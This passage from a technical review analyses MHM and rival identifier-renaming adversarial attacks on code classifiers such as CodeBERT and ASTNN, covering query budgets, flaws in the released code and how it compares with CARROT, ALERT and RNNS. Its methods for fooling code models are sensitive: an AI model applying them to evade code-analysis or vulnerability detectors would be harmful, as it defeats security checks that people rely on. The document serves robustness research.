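An attacker can use a published, fixed list of names without knowing anything about the attacked model. Later literature attributes a fixed list of 1,500 names to MHM, but that figure does not appear in the 2020 paper, where both vocabularies are much larger. A program with five identifiers has 7,500 possible single renamings with a list of 1,500 names, and 25,000 with a list of 5,000.

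Random strings are even easier to obtain, but their effect depends on how the model processes names. A model with a fixed vocabulary would convert nearly all of them to the same "unknown" token, so the attack would only test how the model handles a name it can't recognize. This could still cause an error if the model relied heavily on the original name, but trying more strings for the same variable would add nothing.

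CodeBERT splits an unfamiliar string into several tokens, so different strings give it different inputs. Yang and colleagues note that an extremely long name could change the prediction because it splits into many tokens. Their models also accept at most 512 tokens. If a variable occurs 20 times and its new name takes up 15 more tokens than the old one, the program grows by 300 tokens and its last part may no longer fit. The model may then choose a wrong label because part of the code is missing from its input, which is a different weakness from relying on names.

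### Which identifiers the ports rename

Yang and colleagues write that MHM, like their own attack, renames only local variables, but the 2020 version also renames functions. In the function `larger` from the opening section, their version could rename `a` and `b` but not `larger`. This restriction probably weakens the attack, because a function's name often describes its purpose more directly than its variable names do.

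The original implementation worked only on C programs. To extend it to Java and Python, Yang and colleagues used tree-sitter, a tool that generates parsers for many languages. Their extractor looks for local variables that the snippet defines and initializes. Python has no separate variable declarations, so in practice the extractor has to look for assignments. Parameters evidently count too, since their paper's opening example renames a parameter called `buffer`.

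They also exclude any variable that shares its name with a field, which is a value stored inside an object. Here is a common pattern in Java:

```java
void setSize(int size) {
    this.size = size;
}
```

`this.size` is a field, and the other two occurrences of `size` refer to a parameter. A program that replaced every `size` with `width` would rename the field too, and other methods that still used the old name would stop working. A more careful tool could rename only the parameter. Leaving such variables alone is safer, but then the attack has nothing to rename in this method.

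DrLC's later script has separate naming checks for C and Java. It finds identifiers in Java programs with a parser library and in C programs from the list of tokens. These rules determine how many identifiers MHM can change, but they don't affect the Metropolis-Hastings calculation. If a program has only one or two identifiers that MHM can change, there are few combinations to search.

### How many queries an iteration takes

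Algorithm 1 tests one new program in each iteration. Its counter starts at 1 and the loop runs while the counter is below *m*, so setting *m* to 100 gives 99 proposals. Including the query for the original program, the attack uses 100 queries.

If the attack worked like this, the setting *c* would serve no purpose, because picking 30 names at random and then one of those 30 at random is equivalent to picking one name at random from the start. The setting makes more sense if the program tests all *c* names before deciding.

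The released code tests a batch of candidate names in each iteration. Yang and colleagues mention that MHM needs many queries per iteration, and the log in *attack pretrain models of code* includes exact numbers for one program. MHM-NS succeeded in its 26th iteration after 713 queries, or about 27 per iteration. The intended batch size was 30, so the code presumably dropped a few unusable names. Yang and colleagues built their version on the code that Zhang and colleagues released, which may well have used batches already.

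With 100 iterations and 30 candidates per iteration, the limit is therefore about 3,000 queries. In the same log, MHM-NS used 10,114 queries on the first seven programs it attacked, an average of 1,445 per program. Later experiments with a limit of 100 iterations measured averages above 1,600. All of these averages exceed the 100 queries that one query per iteration would allow.

Unlike the printed algorithm, the code also stops at the first misclassified program, evidently wherever that program is in the batch. In this case it appears to skip the acceptance step. The last line of the log gives an acceptance ratio of exactly 1.000 for the successful renaming, although the ratio of the two error probabilities is 1.166.

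### The acceptance step in the log

The log comes from an attack on a vulnerability classifier with two labels, so the prediction changes when the correct label's probability falls below 0.5. The table shows six of the 26 iterations. The fourth column gives the acceptance ratio calculated from the logged probabilities, and the fifth gives the ratio the program printed.

| Iteration | Renaming | Correct-label probability | Calculated ratio | Printed ratio | Result |
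|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `extradata_size` → `extradada_address` | 0.599 → 0.594 | 1.012 | 1.088 | Accept |
| 13 | `up` → `point` | 0.562 → 0.597 | 0.919 | 1.123 | Accept |
| 21 | `oggfile` → `oggcloud` | 0.565 → 0.557 | 1.018 | 1.018 | Accept |
| 22 | `oggcloud` → `ottchannel` | 0.557 → 0.585 | 0.937 | 0.991 | Reject |
| 25 | `oggcloud` → `gowstage` | 0.564 → 0.584 | 0.953 | 0.982 | Reject |
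| 26 | `point` → `a` | 0.564 → 0.492 | 1.166 | 1.000 | Success |

The program seems to reject every proposal with a printed ratio below one. It rejected all four such proposals, which had ratios from 0.982 to 0.994. The Metropolis-Hastings rule would accept each with at least 98% probability, and the chance of it rejecting all four is about one in 60 million, so the code almost certainly has a cut-off at or just below one.

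In 20 of the 26 iterations, the printed ratio is higher than the one calculated from the probabilities on the same line. The two agree in five iterations, and the printed ratio is lower only for the successful renaming, where it is 1.000. If the printed ratio belonged to a random other name in the batch, it should sometimes be lower as well.

The most likely explanation is that the program calculates the ratio for the best name in the batch but then applies a different renaming, perhaps because it looks up the wrong position in its list. In iteration 13, a ratio of 1.123 means the best name would have lowered the correct label's probability from 0.562 to 0.508, very close to a successful attack. The program instead moved to a name that raised the probability to 0.597. Nine of its 21 accepted renamings made the model more confident in the correct label, which would not happen if the program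 moved to the best name and used a cut-off of one for the ratio.

In this run, MHM-NS behaved much like a random walk that tested about 27 renamings at each step and ended when one of them worked. The log may come from an early version, since the repository's files still use an older name for the method, MHM-LS. If the version that produced the published results had the same problem, those results probably understate how well MHM can perform with these names.

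The log also confirms that the pool of names for a variable can be larger than one batch. Iterations 24 and 25 both tried to rename `oggcloud`, and they started from the same program because the sampler rejected the proposal in iteration 24. The printed ratios were 0.983 and 0.982, but the best ratio would have been the same if both batches had contained every available name.

Three renamings of one variable, from `voy` to `ivoy` to `coid` to `vsoice`, left the correct label's probability unchanged to five decimal places. Perhaps the variable's remaining occurrences lay beyond the 512 tokens that CodeBERT can process. MHM chooses identifiers at random, so it selected this one repeatedly. At the average rate, these three iterations would have used about 80 queries without achieving anything.

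### What happens to the sampling

Even without an indexing error, proposing the best name in a batch changes the method. The derivation of MHM's acceptance ratio assumes that every unused name is equally likely to be proposed. With batches, a name that raises the error probability is much more likely to be proposed than one that lowers it. The correct Metropolis-Hastings ratio would need extra terms for this imbalance, and the released method does not appear to include them.

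In the previous section's example, where ten of 1,000 names succeed, the target distribution puts 31% of the weight on those ten. But if MHM tests a random batch of 30 names and picks the best as its proposal, that proposal is one of the ten in about 26% of iterations, and in the long run MHM spends about 94% of its time on them. With a cut-off at one, it would never leave them once it reached them.

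Batching doesn't reduce the number of queries an attacker needs for the first success. The batch version needs an average of 3.8 iterations, or 114 queries, to find one of the ten names, while testing one name at a time takes about 100. The batch version needs slightly more because it always tests a complete batch.

Batches do help when the attack has to combine renamings. In the previous section's second example, where the label changes only when two identifiers both have helpful names, the averages to the first success are as follows:

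| Rule | Iterations | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| One name, MHM's acceptance ratio | 1,290 | 1,290 |
| Best of 30, MHM's acceptance ratio | 12.5 | 374 |
| Best of 30, reject ratios below one | 11.4 | 341 |
| One name, reject ratios below one | 300 | 300 |

Choosing the best of 30 candidate names reduces the number of queries by about 70%, because MHM is much less likely to discard a helpful name. The cut-off reduces it a little further. Simple hill climbing that tests one name at a time uses fewer queries than either batch version, so the benefit comes from greedy selection rather than from testing names in batches.

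Because it is greedy, the attack also can't pass through worse programs to reach better ones. In the variant of this example where a helpful name on its own lowers the error probability, one-at-a-time MHM still succeeds after about 20,200 proposals on average, but the batch version never does. Only ten of the names are helpful, so a batch of 30 always contains at least 20 ordinary names, and the best name in the batch is always an ordinary one.

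The batch version therefore doesn't sample from the target distribution that Zhang and colleagues define. With a cut-off at one, acceptance is deterministic, and the only randomness is in which identifier and names it tries. The convergence argument in the 2020 paper doesn't apply to the batch version either.

### Where 100 and 30 come from

Yang and colleagues used 30 candidates and attributed this number to the MHM paper, but that paper doesn't recommend a number of candidates. The only setting of 30 in its experiments is the maximum number of iterations for a competing genetic algorithm, which had a population of 32. Yang and colleagues may have taken the number from the released code or misread the paper.

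They set the limit of 100 iterations themselves to keep the computing time manageable. They had first run MHM on 5% of the test data for vulnerability prediction and found that over 95% of the successful examples appeared before the 100th iteration.

The pilot used only about 137 functions, 5% of the 2,732 in the test set. If the rates were similar to those in the full experiment with MHM-NS on CodeBERT, the model would have classified about 87 of these correctly and the attack would have succeeded on about 31. If over 95% of those successes came within the first 100 iterations, at most one came later. The percentage also depends on how long the pilot ran, which Yang and colleagues do not report. If they stopped it at 150 iterations, they would have missed any later successes.

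They applied the same limit to authorship attribution and clone detection (deciding whether two pieces of code do the same thing). The pilot covered neither task. In the log, the vulnerability classifier gave the correct label a probability of only 0.599 before the attack began, so a small change was enough. A classifier that starts at 0.99 may need several combined renamings, and 100 iterations could then be too few.

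### The cost of one attack

DrLC's scripts use much smaller defaults, 20 iterations and 10 candidates. The table compares the maximum number of queries under each setting, including one query for the original program. The times assume about 17 queries per second, based on Yang and colleagues' log, where 10,114 queries took 9.78 minutes.

| Setting | Iterations | Names per iteration | Maximum queries | Time |
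|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm 1 with *m* = 100 | 99 | 1 | 100 | 6 seconds |
| DrLC's defaults, tested in batches | 20 | 10 | 201 | 12 seconds |
| Yang and colleagues | 100 | 30 | 3,001 | 2.9 minutes |

If the code resubmitted the current program with every batch, the totals would rise slightly, by 20 queries under DrLC's defaults and by 100 under those of Yang and colleagues.

An attack uses the maximum number of queries only when it fails. Three of the first seven programs in the log were failures. If each ran for 100 iterations at 27 queries per iteration, they used about 8,200 of the 10,114 queries, or roughly 80%. The average number of queries MHM uses therefore depends heavily on how often it fails, and a high reported average may mostly reflect the limit chosen for the study.

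Three minutes per program is practical in a laboratory, but a full test set takes much longer. At the log's average of 1.4 minutes per program, attacking the roughly 1,740 test functions that CodeBERT classified correctly would take about 40 hours on one machine. Yang and colleagues split the test set into chunks of 400 and processed them in parallel.

Different attacks can have different query budgets even with the same settings. Under DrLC's defaults, the alternative attack in the same script can make more than 1,000 queries over 20 iterations, whereas MHM gets 200.

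The share of possible renamings that a query budget can cover also depends on the list of names. A program with five identifiers and a list of 5,000 names has 25,000 possible single renamings, of which 3,000 queries can test at most 12% and DrLC's 200 at most 0.8%. With MHM-NS, if each of the five variables occurs three times, each has at most 90 candidate names. That makes at most 450 single renamings, so 3,000 queries could test each one more than six times. A higher query limit would let MHM try many new names from the large list, but MHM-NS would soon run out of new names and could benefit only from new combinations.

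## Experiments on functionality classifiers by the method's authors

Zhang and colleagues tested MHM on the OJ dataset, which has 500 student programs for each of 104 problems. They discarded any of the 52,000 programs that a C++ parser could not parse, which left 38,924 for training and 9,718 for testing. They also deleted comments and macros such as `#include`, and replaced text strings, whole numbers and decimals with one placeholder for each type.

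Replacing constants with placeholders may have made the classifiers easier to fool. A program that converts minutes to hours usually contains the number 60, and one that answers a yes-or-no question may print "YES" or "NO". A classifier could use these constants as clues, and renaming identifiers can't change them. With the constants and comments removed, identifiers were almost the only words in a program that the student had chosen freely.

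### Results on the two models

Zhang and colleagues attacked two models, a bidirectional LSTM with 92.9% accuracy and ASTNN with 98.2%. For each model, they randomly selected 1,000 test programs that it classified correctly. MHM found renamings that made the LSTM misclassify 71.3% of its programs and ASTNN misclassify 92.1%.

With samples of this size, chance could shift the first figure by about three percentage points and the second by about two, so ASTNN was clearly easier to fool. It makes far fewer mistakes than the LSTM on unaltered programs, so higher accuracy on those programs did not indicate greater robustness here. If the samples were representative, an attacker using MHM could reduce accuracy on the whole test set to about 27% for the LSTM and 8% for ASTNN.

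Zhang and colleagues don't explain why ASTNN, the better model on ordinary programs, did worse under attack. Its larger vocabulary may have given MHM more names to try that the model could tell apart. ASTNN may also have learned to use names more effectively, which would improve its results on ordinary programs but make it more vulnerable to renaming.

After restoring the macros and constants, Zhang and colleagues found that every MHM example compiled and gave the same results as its original on the test cases. The published rules allow identifiers to be given the names of library functions, so either MHM's code excluded those names or collisions with them did no harm.

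### The genetic algorithm used for comparison

For comparison, Zhang and colleagues ran GeneticAttack, which Alzantot and colleagues designed in 2018 to fool classifiers of English text. It keeps a population of altered texts, replaces words with others that have similar vectors, and builds each new generation from the most promising results. Zhang and colleagues also trained a language model on OJ to filter out implausible programs, and ran the attack with and without this filter.

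| Attack and model | Success rate | Label changed | Valid programs among these |
|---|---|---|---|
| MHM on ASTNN | 92.1% | 92.1% | all |
| MHM on the LSTM | 71.3% | 71.3% | all |
| Genetic attack on the LSTM | 10.3% | 92.5% | 11.1% |
| Genetic attack on the LSTM, without the language model | 8.9% | 92.0% | 9.7% |

The genetic attack usually produced text that was no longer a valid program. It could rename one occurrence of a variable and leave the others, or replace a keyword with something else. It couldn't attack ASTNN, which has to parse a program before classifying it. Even the 10.3% counted as valid may be too high, since the validity check seems to have tested only whether the code compiled. A program in which `+` has become `-` would pass, although it computes something different.

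However, the genetic attack changed the LSTM's prediction more often than MHM did. It did worse overall because it ignored the rules of the programming language, and a version that renamed every occurrence of an identifier together would also have produced valid programs. The experiment shows that consistent renaming is a better way to alter code than replacing single words, but not that Metropolis-Hastings sampling chooses names better than a genetic algorithm.

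### From `sushu` to `maxindex`

In one successful attack, MHM renamed the variable `sushu` ("prime number") to `maxindex`, and the model no longer classified the program correctly. Zhang and colleagues interpret this using a distinction Ilyas and colleagues drew for image classifiers in 2019, between features that are only useful and features that are also robust.

Suppose there are only two labels, written as *y* = 1 and *y* = −1. A feature *f* is a number computed from the program *x*. The definitions are:

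- *f* is useful if the average of *y* · *f*(*x*) is at least some positive number ρ.
- *f* is robust if the average is still at least some positive number γ after an attacker has altered every program, within the rules, to make *y* · *f*(*x*) as low as possible.

In an invented example, let *y* be 1 for programs that test for primes and −1 for the rest, with equal numbers of each. Let *f* be 1 if a program contains the name `sushu` and −1 if it doesn't. If 60% of the prime programs and 1% of the others use the name, the average of *y* · *f* is 0.2 for the prime programs and 0.98 for the others, or 0.59 overall, so the feature is quite useful. But an attacker can remove `sushu` from every prime program that has it and add it to every other program, which brings the average down to −1. No positive γ is then possible, so the feature is not robust.

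The new name can matter as much as the loss of the old one, as their other example, renaming `a` to `argc`, shows more clearly. The name `a` gives almost no information about what a program does, so losing it should affect the model little, and the damage presumably comes from what the model has learned about `argc`.

These are plausible readings of two selected examples. Zhang and colleagues tested these readings only indirectly, by retraining the models on renamed programs. They didn't measure how closely individual names track the labels in OJ or train the same models without names to see how much accuracy depended on them.

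### Adversarial training

A model trained on prime programs with names like `maxindex` should learn to rely less on `sushu`. Zhang and colleagues used MHM to make 2,000 adversarial examples from the training set, added them to it with their correct labels, and trained new models from scratch. They then attacked the new models with MHM. The last column below is calculated from the other two and shows the accuracy each model would have on the whole test set under attack.

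| Model | Accuracy | MHM success rate | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 92.9% | 71.3% | 27% |
| LSTM, retrained | 94.0% | 46.4% | 50% |
| ASTNN | 98.2% | 92.1% | 8% |
| ASTNN, retrained | 98.1% | 54.7% | 44% |

Both models became much harder to fool, and neither lost much accuracy. The LSTM's accuracy rose by 1.1 percentage points, or about 107 more correctly classified programs in the test set. Random choice of test programs wouldn't normally produce a gain that large, but accuracy can also vary between training runs of the same network, and the paper doesn't report by how much.

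Zhang and colleagues conclude that retraining breaks the link between names and labels, so that names are "no longer useful for classification". In their own experiments, however, MHM still fooled the retrained models on about half the programs. This is unsurprising, because each problem had on average about 19 new examples alongside about 374 original programs in which names were still linked to labels.

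In tests with 1,000 to 3,000 examples, adding more tended to make the models more robust, but beyond a certain point it lowered their accuracy. Zhang and colleagues considered 2,000 a reasonable compromise.

A useful control would have been to add 2,000 randomly renamed programs, without checking whether they fooled the model. Random renaming also weakens the link between names and labels, and it requires no queries. Without this control, it isn't clear how much of the improvement depended on MHM finding adversarial examples.

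### What the experiment couldn't settle

The experiments had no similar control for the attack itself. Comparing MHM with an attack that renames identifiers at random, using the same number of queries, would show whether the acceptance rule helps. When a single renaming is enough, the rule doesn't affect how long the attack takes to first succeed, as the example with 1,000 names showed. If the classification of many students' programs depends on one telling name, as it may have for the `sushu` program, random renaming could work almost as well as MHM.

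Zhang and colleagues report that the genetic attack took several days and MHM several hours, but they give no other measure of efficiency. Without query counts, their success rates don't show whether MHM would be practical against a service that limits queries.

The data also suit a renaming attack unusually well. Students solving the same problem read the same description, and many will take their variable names from it. A classifier trained on hundreds of their solutions can learn these names as shortcuts. Other groups have since run MHM on Java250, but that dataset also consists of many Java solutions to each of 250 problems. In ordinary software, few functions exist in hundreds of versions by different people, so an attack may have fewer such shortcuts to exploit.

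### CARROT replaces sampling with hill climbing

The group's later paper *Towards Robustness of Deep Program Processing Models* (2022) introduced CARROT, a set of tools for attacking classifiers, measuring their robustness and retraining them. By then the group considered MHM inefficient because it draws names uniformly at random, so most of its queries go to names that don't help, and because it needs several queries for each step. The group also wanted an attack that could change more than names.

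CARROT uses hill climbing. At each step it makes a batch of altered programs and submits them all to the model. If the model misclassifies one, the attack stops. Otherwise CARROT moves to the program with the lowest probability for the correct label, but only if that probability is lower than the current program's.

One version, I-CARROT, renames identifiers and uses gradients to choose the names. Each name in the model's vocabulary has a vector *e*, and the model's loss *L* rises as the probability of the correct label falls. The gradient of *L* with respect to *e*(*s*) shows in which direction to move the vector of the old name *s* so that the loss rises fastest. For each possible new name *t*, I-CARROT calculates

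score(*t*) = [(*e*(*t*) − *e*(*s*)) / ‖*e*(*t*) − *e*(*s*)‖] · ∂*L*/∂*e*(*s*)

The fraction is the direction from the old name to the new one, scaled to length 1. If the gradient is (3, 1), a name in the direction (1, 0) scores 3, one in the direction (0, 1) scores 1, and one in the direction (−1, 0) scores −3. I-CARROT tests the highest-scoring names, up to 40 per step in the main experiments.

A gradient is reliable only for tiny changes, and another name's vector may be far away, so a high score doesn't guarantee a higher loss. I-CARROT therefore uses the gradient only to shortlist names, then queries the model to find which ones work. An attacker needs white-box access to calculate the gradient, whereas MHM needs only the model's output.

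The other version, S-CARROT, inserts statements that do nothing, such as `if(false);`, or removes ones it inserted earlier, without changing any names. It needs no gradients. A compiler or a simple cleaning step could delete these statements before classification, but the models in the study had no such step.

### MHM's cost beside CARROT's

The group ran the attacks on functionality classification with OJ, clone detection, and defect prediction (here meaning predicting whether a submitted program would pass its tests or fail in one of three ways). The seven models included an LSTM and ASTNN again, a GRU (a simpler relative of the LSTM) and CodeBERT. The group attacked a random fifth of each test set, about 2,080 programs for OJ, and averaged the results of five runs.

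The table lists the maximum number of queries each attack could use, which is the batch size times the number of iterations. The averages cover the GRU, the LSTM and ASTNN on all three tasks.

| Attack | Limit for GRU, LSTM, ASTNN | Limit for the other models | Average queries per success | Average time per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random renaming | 100 | 40 | not given | not given |
| MHM | 2,000 | 200 | 457 | 5.8 s |
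| I-CARROT | 2,000 | 200 | 174 | 2.6 s |
| S-CARROT | 800 | 200 | 210 | 2.1 s |

I-CARROT took slightly longer per query than MHM, about 15 milliseconds against 13, so it was faster only because it needed fewer queries. The difference in queries was largest for ASTNN on OJ, where I-CARROT used 123 queries per success and MHM used about ten times as many. MHM had only 50 iterations, so it must have used around 25 queries or more per iteration. This confirms that the authors' own version of MHM tests names in batches, unlike the printed algorithm.

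I-CARROT was also more effective. Averaged over the models and tasks, it reduced performance by 87.2% of its original value, compared with 75.5% for MHM. For functionality classification, where performance means accuracy, this percentage is the same as the attack success rate. For example, if accuracy falls from 90% to 45%, the attack has made the model misclassify half of the programs it had classified correctly.

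On OJ, fewer than 2% of programs withstood both CARROT attacks when the model was the GRU, the LSTM or ASTNN. On average, about 19 times as many withstood MHM. For the LSTM, 1.4% withstood both CARROT attacks, so if the average ratio held for that model, about 27% withstood MHM, close to the 28.7% in the 2020 experiment.

These results justify calling MHM inefficient compared with an attack that uses gradients, but not compared with other black-box attacks that rename identifiers. I-CARROT differs from MHM both in how it picks names and in which renamings it accepts, so the experiment can't show which change helped more. S-CARROT is a black-box attack, but it makes a different kind of edit, and its lower cap of 800 queries also kept its average down.

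### Random renaming as a control

CARROT's random renaming attack comes closer to the control missing from the 2020 experiments. It proposes one random renaming at a time and keeps it only if the probability of the correct label falls. This is hill climbing with a batch size of one, though *Towards Robustness of Deep Program Processing Models* describes it as a degenerate form of MHM. In the earlier example with two identifiers, this rule was much faster than MHM's.

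With at most 100 queries per program, random renaming reduced performance by 66.1% for the GRU, 60.0% for the LSTM and 45.7% for ASTNN, averaged over the three tasks. With at most 40 queries, it reduced CodeBERT's performance by 61.6%, averaged over functionality classification and defect prediction. MHM's overall average reduction was higher, at 75.5%, but it was allowed five to twenty times as many queries. Random renaming therefore achieves much of MHM's effect, though it is a far simpler attack.

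The study doesn't compare the attacks at equal query budgets, but the results under its two sets of limits give some idea of how such a comparison would turn out. With 2,000 queries, MHM flipped more OJ programs than random renaming and random statement insertion did together. With 200 queries, on the other models, MHM generally did worse on OJ and defect prediction than the two random attacks, which had only 80 queries between them.

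The group calls this result "peculiar" and suggests that MHM becomes completely random with a batch of only ten names. That can't be the whole explanation, because the attacks that outperformed MHM also choose edits at random. They may have done better because they reject every harmful change, or because they can insert statements as well as rename identifiers. MHM's advantage over random search in this study seems to depend on a large query budget, and nothing indicates that the Metropolis-Hastings rule helped on OJ.

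Randomness did help in clone detection, where MHM did much better than CARROT against ASTNN and one other model. The group found from its logs that I-CARROT often got stuck on this task. If none of the names on its shortlist lowers the probability of the correct label, the program and the gradient stay the same, so the next time I-CARROT tries to rename that identifier, it gets the same shortlist. MHM draws new names each time, so it can still find one that works.

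This also contradicts the same paper's theoretical remark that hill climbing is a special case of Metropolis-Hastings sampling and that S-CARROT therefore converges to the same distribution. A search that accepts only improvements gets stuck, as in the island example.

### Removing names, or retraining

The CARROT study also attacked the tree-based network of Mou and colleagues, which originally ignored variable names and was therefore immune to renaming. The CARROT group rebuilt the network and, after consulting Mou and colleagues, added names to its input to simplify the implementation. The rebuilt network's accuracy on OJ was 90.6%, lower than the 94.0% originally reported without names, and random renaming reduced its performance by 65.2% on average over the three tasks. Adding names made the network vulnerable to renaming without visibly improving its accuracy on OJ, though the two versions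 may differ in other ways that explain the lower accuracy.

One of the paper's recommendations is to rename the first identifier in every program `var1`, the second `var2`, and so on, before training and classification. A program and its renamed versions would then look the same to the model, so MHM could not change the model's prediction. The group warns that this could also remove important information and greatly reduce accuracy. The 94.0% accuracy reported by Mou and colleagues suggests that the loss on OJ might be modest, though it could be larger in tasks where names matter more.

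Retraining with CARROT's examples gave weaker protection. For the LSTM on OJ, the share of programs that withstood both CARROT attacks rose from 1.4% to 19.4%, which the group describes as a 13.8-fold improvement.

Averaged across the LSTM and ASTNN on OJ and clone detection, training on CARROT's examples raised robustness 5.3-fold, and training on MHM's raised it 3.1-fold. The comparison favored CARROT in two ways. On OJ, the CARROT models trained on 4,000 extra examples and the MHM models on 2,000. The group also measured robustness with the same two attacks that had produced CARROT's training examples. One of those attacks inserts statements, but MHM only renames identifiers, so its examples contain no inserted statements. In clone detection, an LSTM retrained with MHM became slightly worse at resisting inserted statements.

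### CodeBERT-Attack

The group's third method, CodeBERT-Attack, appeared in 2023, but work on it had begun by October 2020, the date on the script in which DrLC runs it alongside MHM on OJ. The script's annealed alternative to MHM is a variant of this attack. The standard version is greedy, like CARROT, but it doesn't need the attacked model's gradients. With the default settings, each step works as follows:

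1. It picks the five identifiers that appear to matter most to the classifier.
2. For each one, CodeBERT suggests up to ten new names that fit the surrounding code.
3. The classifier labels all the resulting programs, up to 50 of them, and the attack stops if any label is wrong.
4. Otherwise, the attack moves to the program with the lowest probability for the correct label. If that is no lower than before, it gives up.

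CodeBERT-Attack changes both of MHM's random choices, which identifier to rename and what to call it. It focuses on identifiers that influence the prediction and on names a programmer might plausibly have used. It may therefore miss an implausible name that would have fooled the classifier, and it can't recover from a step where no renaming helps.

The annealed variant picks a candidate at random, with probability inversely proportional to the probability the classifier gives the correct label. A candidate that lowers the label's probability to 0.3 is picked three times as often as one that leaves it at 0.9. But at the start of an attack, the label's probability is close to 1 for most candidates. A candidate at 0.95 is only about 3% more likely to be picked than one at 0.98, so the early choices are almost uniform, much like MHM's.

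Under the default settings, CodeBERT-Attack can make more than five times as many queries as MHM, so a higher success rate could come from its better choice of names or from the extra queries.

The script's average times can also be misleading because they include only successful attacks. Suppose an attack succeeds on 60 programs in 5 seconds each and fails on 40 others after 60 seconds each. The script would report an average of 5 seconds, although the attacker would have spent 45 seconds per success. Leaving out failures understates the running time of MHM more than that of CodeBERT-Attack, because MHM continues to its iteration limit when it fails, whereas CodeBERT-Attack is greedy and stops at the first step that brings no improvement.

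## Comparisons with other search methods

Independent groups have compared MHM with other renaming attacks and reached opposite conclusions. Du, Wen and colleagues (2023), in *An Extensive Study on Adversarial Attack against Pre-trained Models of Code*, found MHM the most successful of five attacks. Wen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Variable Renaming-Based Adversarial Test Generation for Code Model*, found it the weakest of seven searches guided by the model's output. Du and colleagues let each attack use its own kind of replacement names, while Wen, Hu and colleagues gave every search the same ones. This difference explains much, but not all, of the disagreement.

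Researchers who attack English text had met the problem earlier. In *Searching for a Search Method*, Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020) distinguish the search algorithm from the search space (the set of edits it may make) and the query budget. They complain that new attacks often change both the algorithm and the space, so nobody can tell which change raised the success rate. One of their examples is MHA, the text attack that preceded MHM. Its paper claimed an advantage over a genetic attack that, unlike MHA, had to preserve the text's meaning. Yoo and colleagues also failed to replicate MHA's results and left it out of their benchmark.

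In that benchmark, the search space mattered more than the algorithm. Against a BERT classifier of Yelp reviews, greedy search succeeded 39.5% of the time with one set of permitted word substitutions and 93.2% with another. With the first set, success rates across algorithms ranged only from 29.9% to 47.2%.

### The rival searches

The table describes the renaming searches that appear in these comparisons.

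| Search | How it chooses renamings |
|---|---|
| Greedy | At each step, keeps the available name that most lowers the correct label's probability |
| Beam | Works like greedy search, but carries several of the best programs forward instead of one |
| Genetic | Keeps a population of renamed programs, mixes their renamings and adds random changes |
| ALERT | Runs a greedy search on names suggested by a language model, then a genetic search if that fails |
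| WIR-Random | Ranks identifiers by how much the prediction changes when a placeholder replaces them, then tries random names for each in turn |
| ACCENT | Tries the names whose vectors are closest to the old name's, and keeps the best |
| PWVS | Works like greedy search, but recalculates each identifier's effect after every replacement |
| CodeAttack | Works like greedy search, but rejects changes that depart too far from the original code |
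| RNNS | Predicts which names to test next from the vectors of names that have already helped |

In ALERT, which Yang and colleagues designed, the genetic stage reuses the best replacement that the greedy stage found for each variable.

### Each attack with its own names

Du and colleagues attacked CodeBERT, CodeGPT (a left-to-right code generator) and PLBART (an encoder-decoder model like CodeT5). They used 4,000 test programs for each of three tasks, which were clone detection, vulnerability detection and code summarization. MHM ran for up to 100 iterations, with 30 candidate names in each. The fourth column below averages only the two classification tasks, and the last divides the overall success rate by the number of queries.

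| Attack | New names | Success, all tasks | Success, classification | Average queries | Points of success per 100 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MHM | Random | 57.8% | 41.5% | 1,614 | 3.6 |
| WIR-Random | Random | 38.8% | 25.7% | 213 | 18.2 |
| ACCENT | Similar to the old name | 36.4% | 31.3% | 160 | 22.8 |
| ALERT | Suggested by a language model | 20.3% | 9.4% | 1,946 | 1.0 |
| StyleTransfer | None, rewrites statements | 12.1% | 9.7% | 446 | 2.7 |

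MHM had the highest success rate in seven of the nine combinations of model and task. The exceptions were clone detection and vulnerability detection with PLBART, where ACCENT did better.

Summarization raises MHM's average success rate considerably. A summary has no correct label, so the attack counts as a success if the model's summary has a BLEU score of zero, which essentially means it shares no run of four words with the human-written one. The models' summaries scored only 15 to 19 out of 100 before any attack, so there was little overlap to remove, and MHM succeeded about 91% of the time. Without summarization, its average falls to 41.5%, which is still far above ALERT's.

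ALERT also used more queries than MHM, so a smaller budget can't explain its poor results. WIR-Random and ACCENT are harder to judge because they used so few queries. *HogVul* (2026), which presents an attack on vulnerability detectors, proposes dividing the success rate by the number of queries, as in the last column. By that measure, MHM was about a fifth as efficient as WIR-Random. But the measure favors attacks that stop early, because attacks succeed on the easiest programs first and later queries add fewer successes. A fairer test would count the programs on which MHM had succeeded after its first 213 queries, but the published averages don't show this.

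WIR-Random is the most informative comparison because it also draws names at random. It goes through the identifiers once, trying up to 30 names for each. A failed attack on a program with seven identifiers takes about 217 queries, seven to rank the identifiers and 210 to test names. In 100 iterations on the same program, MHM would visit each identifier about 14 times and could test more than 400 names for it. MHM's 19-point lead could therefore come from trying many more names rather than from the Metropolis-Hastings rule.

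Another test on CodeBERT supports this reading. Du and colleagues let the attacks replace only one or three identifiers, all from one kind of statement. In clone detection, with a single identifier from a `for` statement, MHM succeeded 16.1% of the time and WIR-Random 3.1%. With only one identifier to change, the acceptance rule can't speed up the first success, so MHM's advantage presumably came from the number of names it tried. With three identifiers, the rates were 26.1% and 14.3%, so the ratio between them fell from about five to less than two. It should have risen if MHM were especially good at combining renamings.

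Du and colleagues then designed BeamAttack. Like ALERT, it takes its names from CodeBERT, but it starts with identifiers in the kinds of statement that had proved most vulnerable and uses beam search to choose the names. Across 18 experiments, BeamAttack's success rate was about 21% higher than ALERT's in relative terms, with 12% fewer queries. For clone detection on CodeBERT, its success rate was 22.4%, compared with 14.5% for ALERT. MHM reached 47.1% on the same task with random names, so the better search closed only about a quarter of the gap between ALERT and MHM.

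### RNNS and its large list of names

Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *A Black-Box Attack on Code Models via Representation Nearest Neighbor Search*, compared their attack, RNNS, with MHM and ALERT. The lead author is Jie Zhang, not the Huangzhao Zhang who led the work on MHM, but the two teams share one member, Yang Liu. RNNS collects variable names from public code and turns each into a vector *E*. It first tests which variables in the program most affect the model's output, then works through them in that order. For each variable, it predicts where in the space of vectors a good name might lie:

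Δ ← 0.8 Δ + 0.2 [*E*(current name) − *E*(previous name)]

seed = *E*(current name) + Δ

The current name is the best found so far, the previous name is the one it replaced, and Δ starts at zero. If the vector has just moved from (0, 0) to (1, 0), Δ becomes (0.2, 0) and the seed is (1.2, 0), a little further in the same direction. Computing the seed requires no queries. RNNS then tests the 60 names closest to the seed, which must also resemble the original name and differ from it in length by fewer than four characters. It repeats this up to six times per variable.

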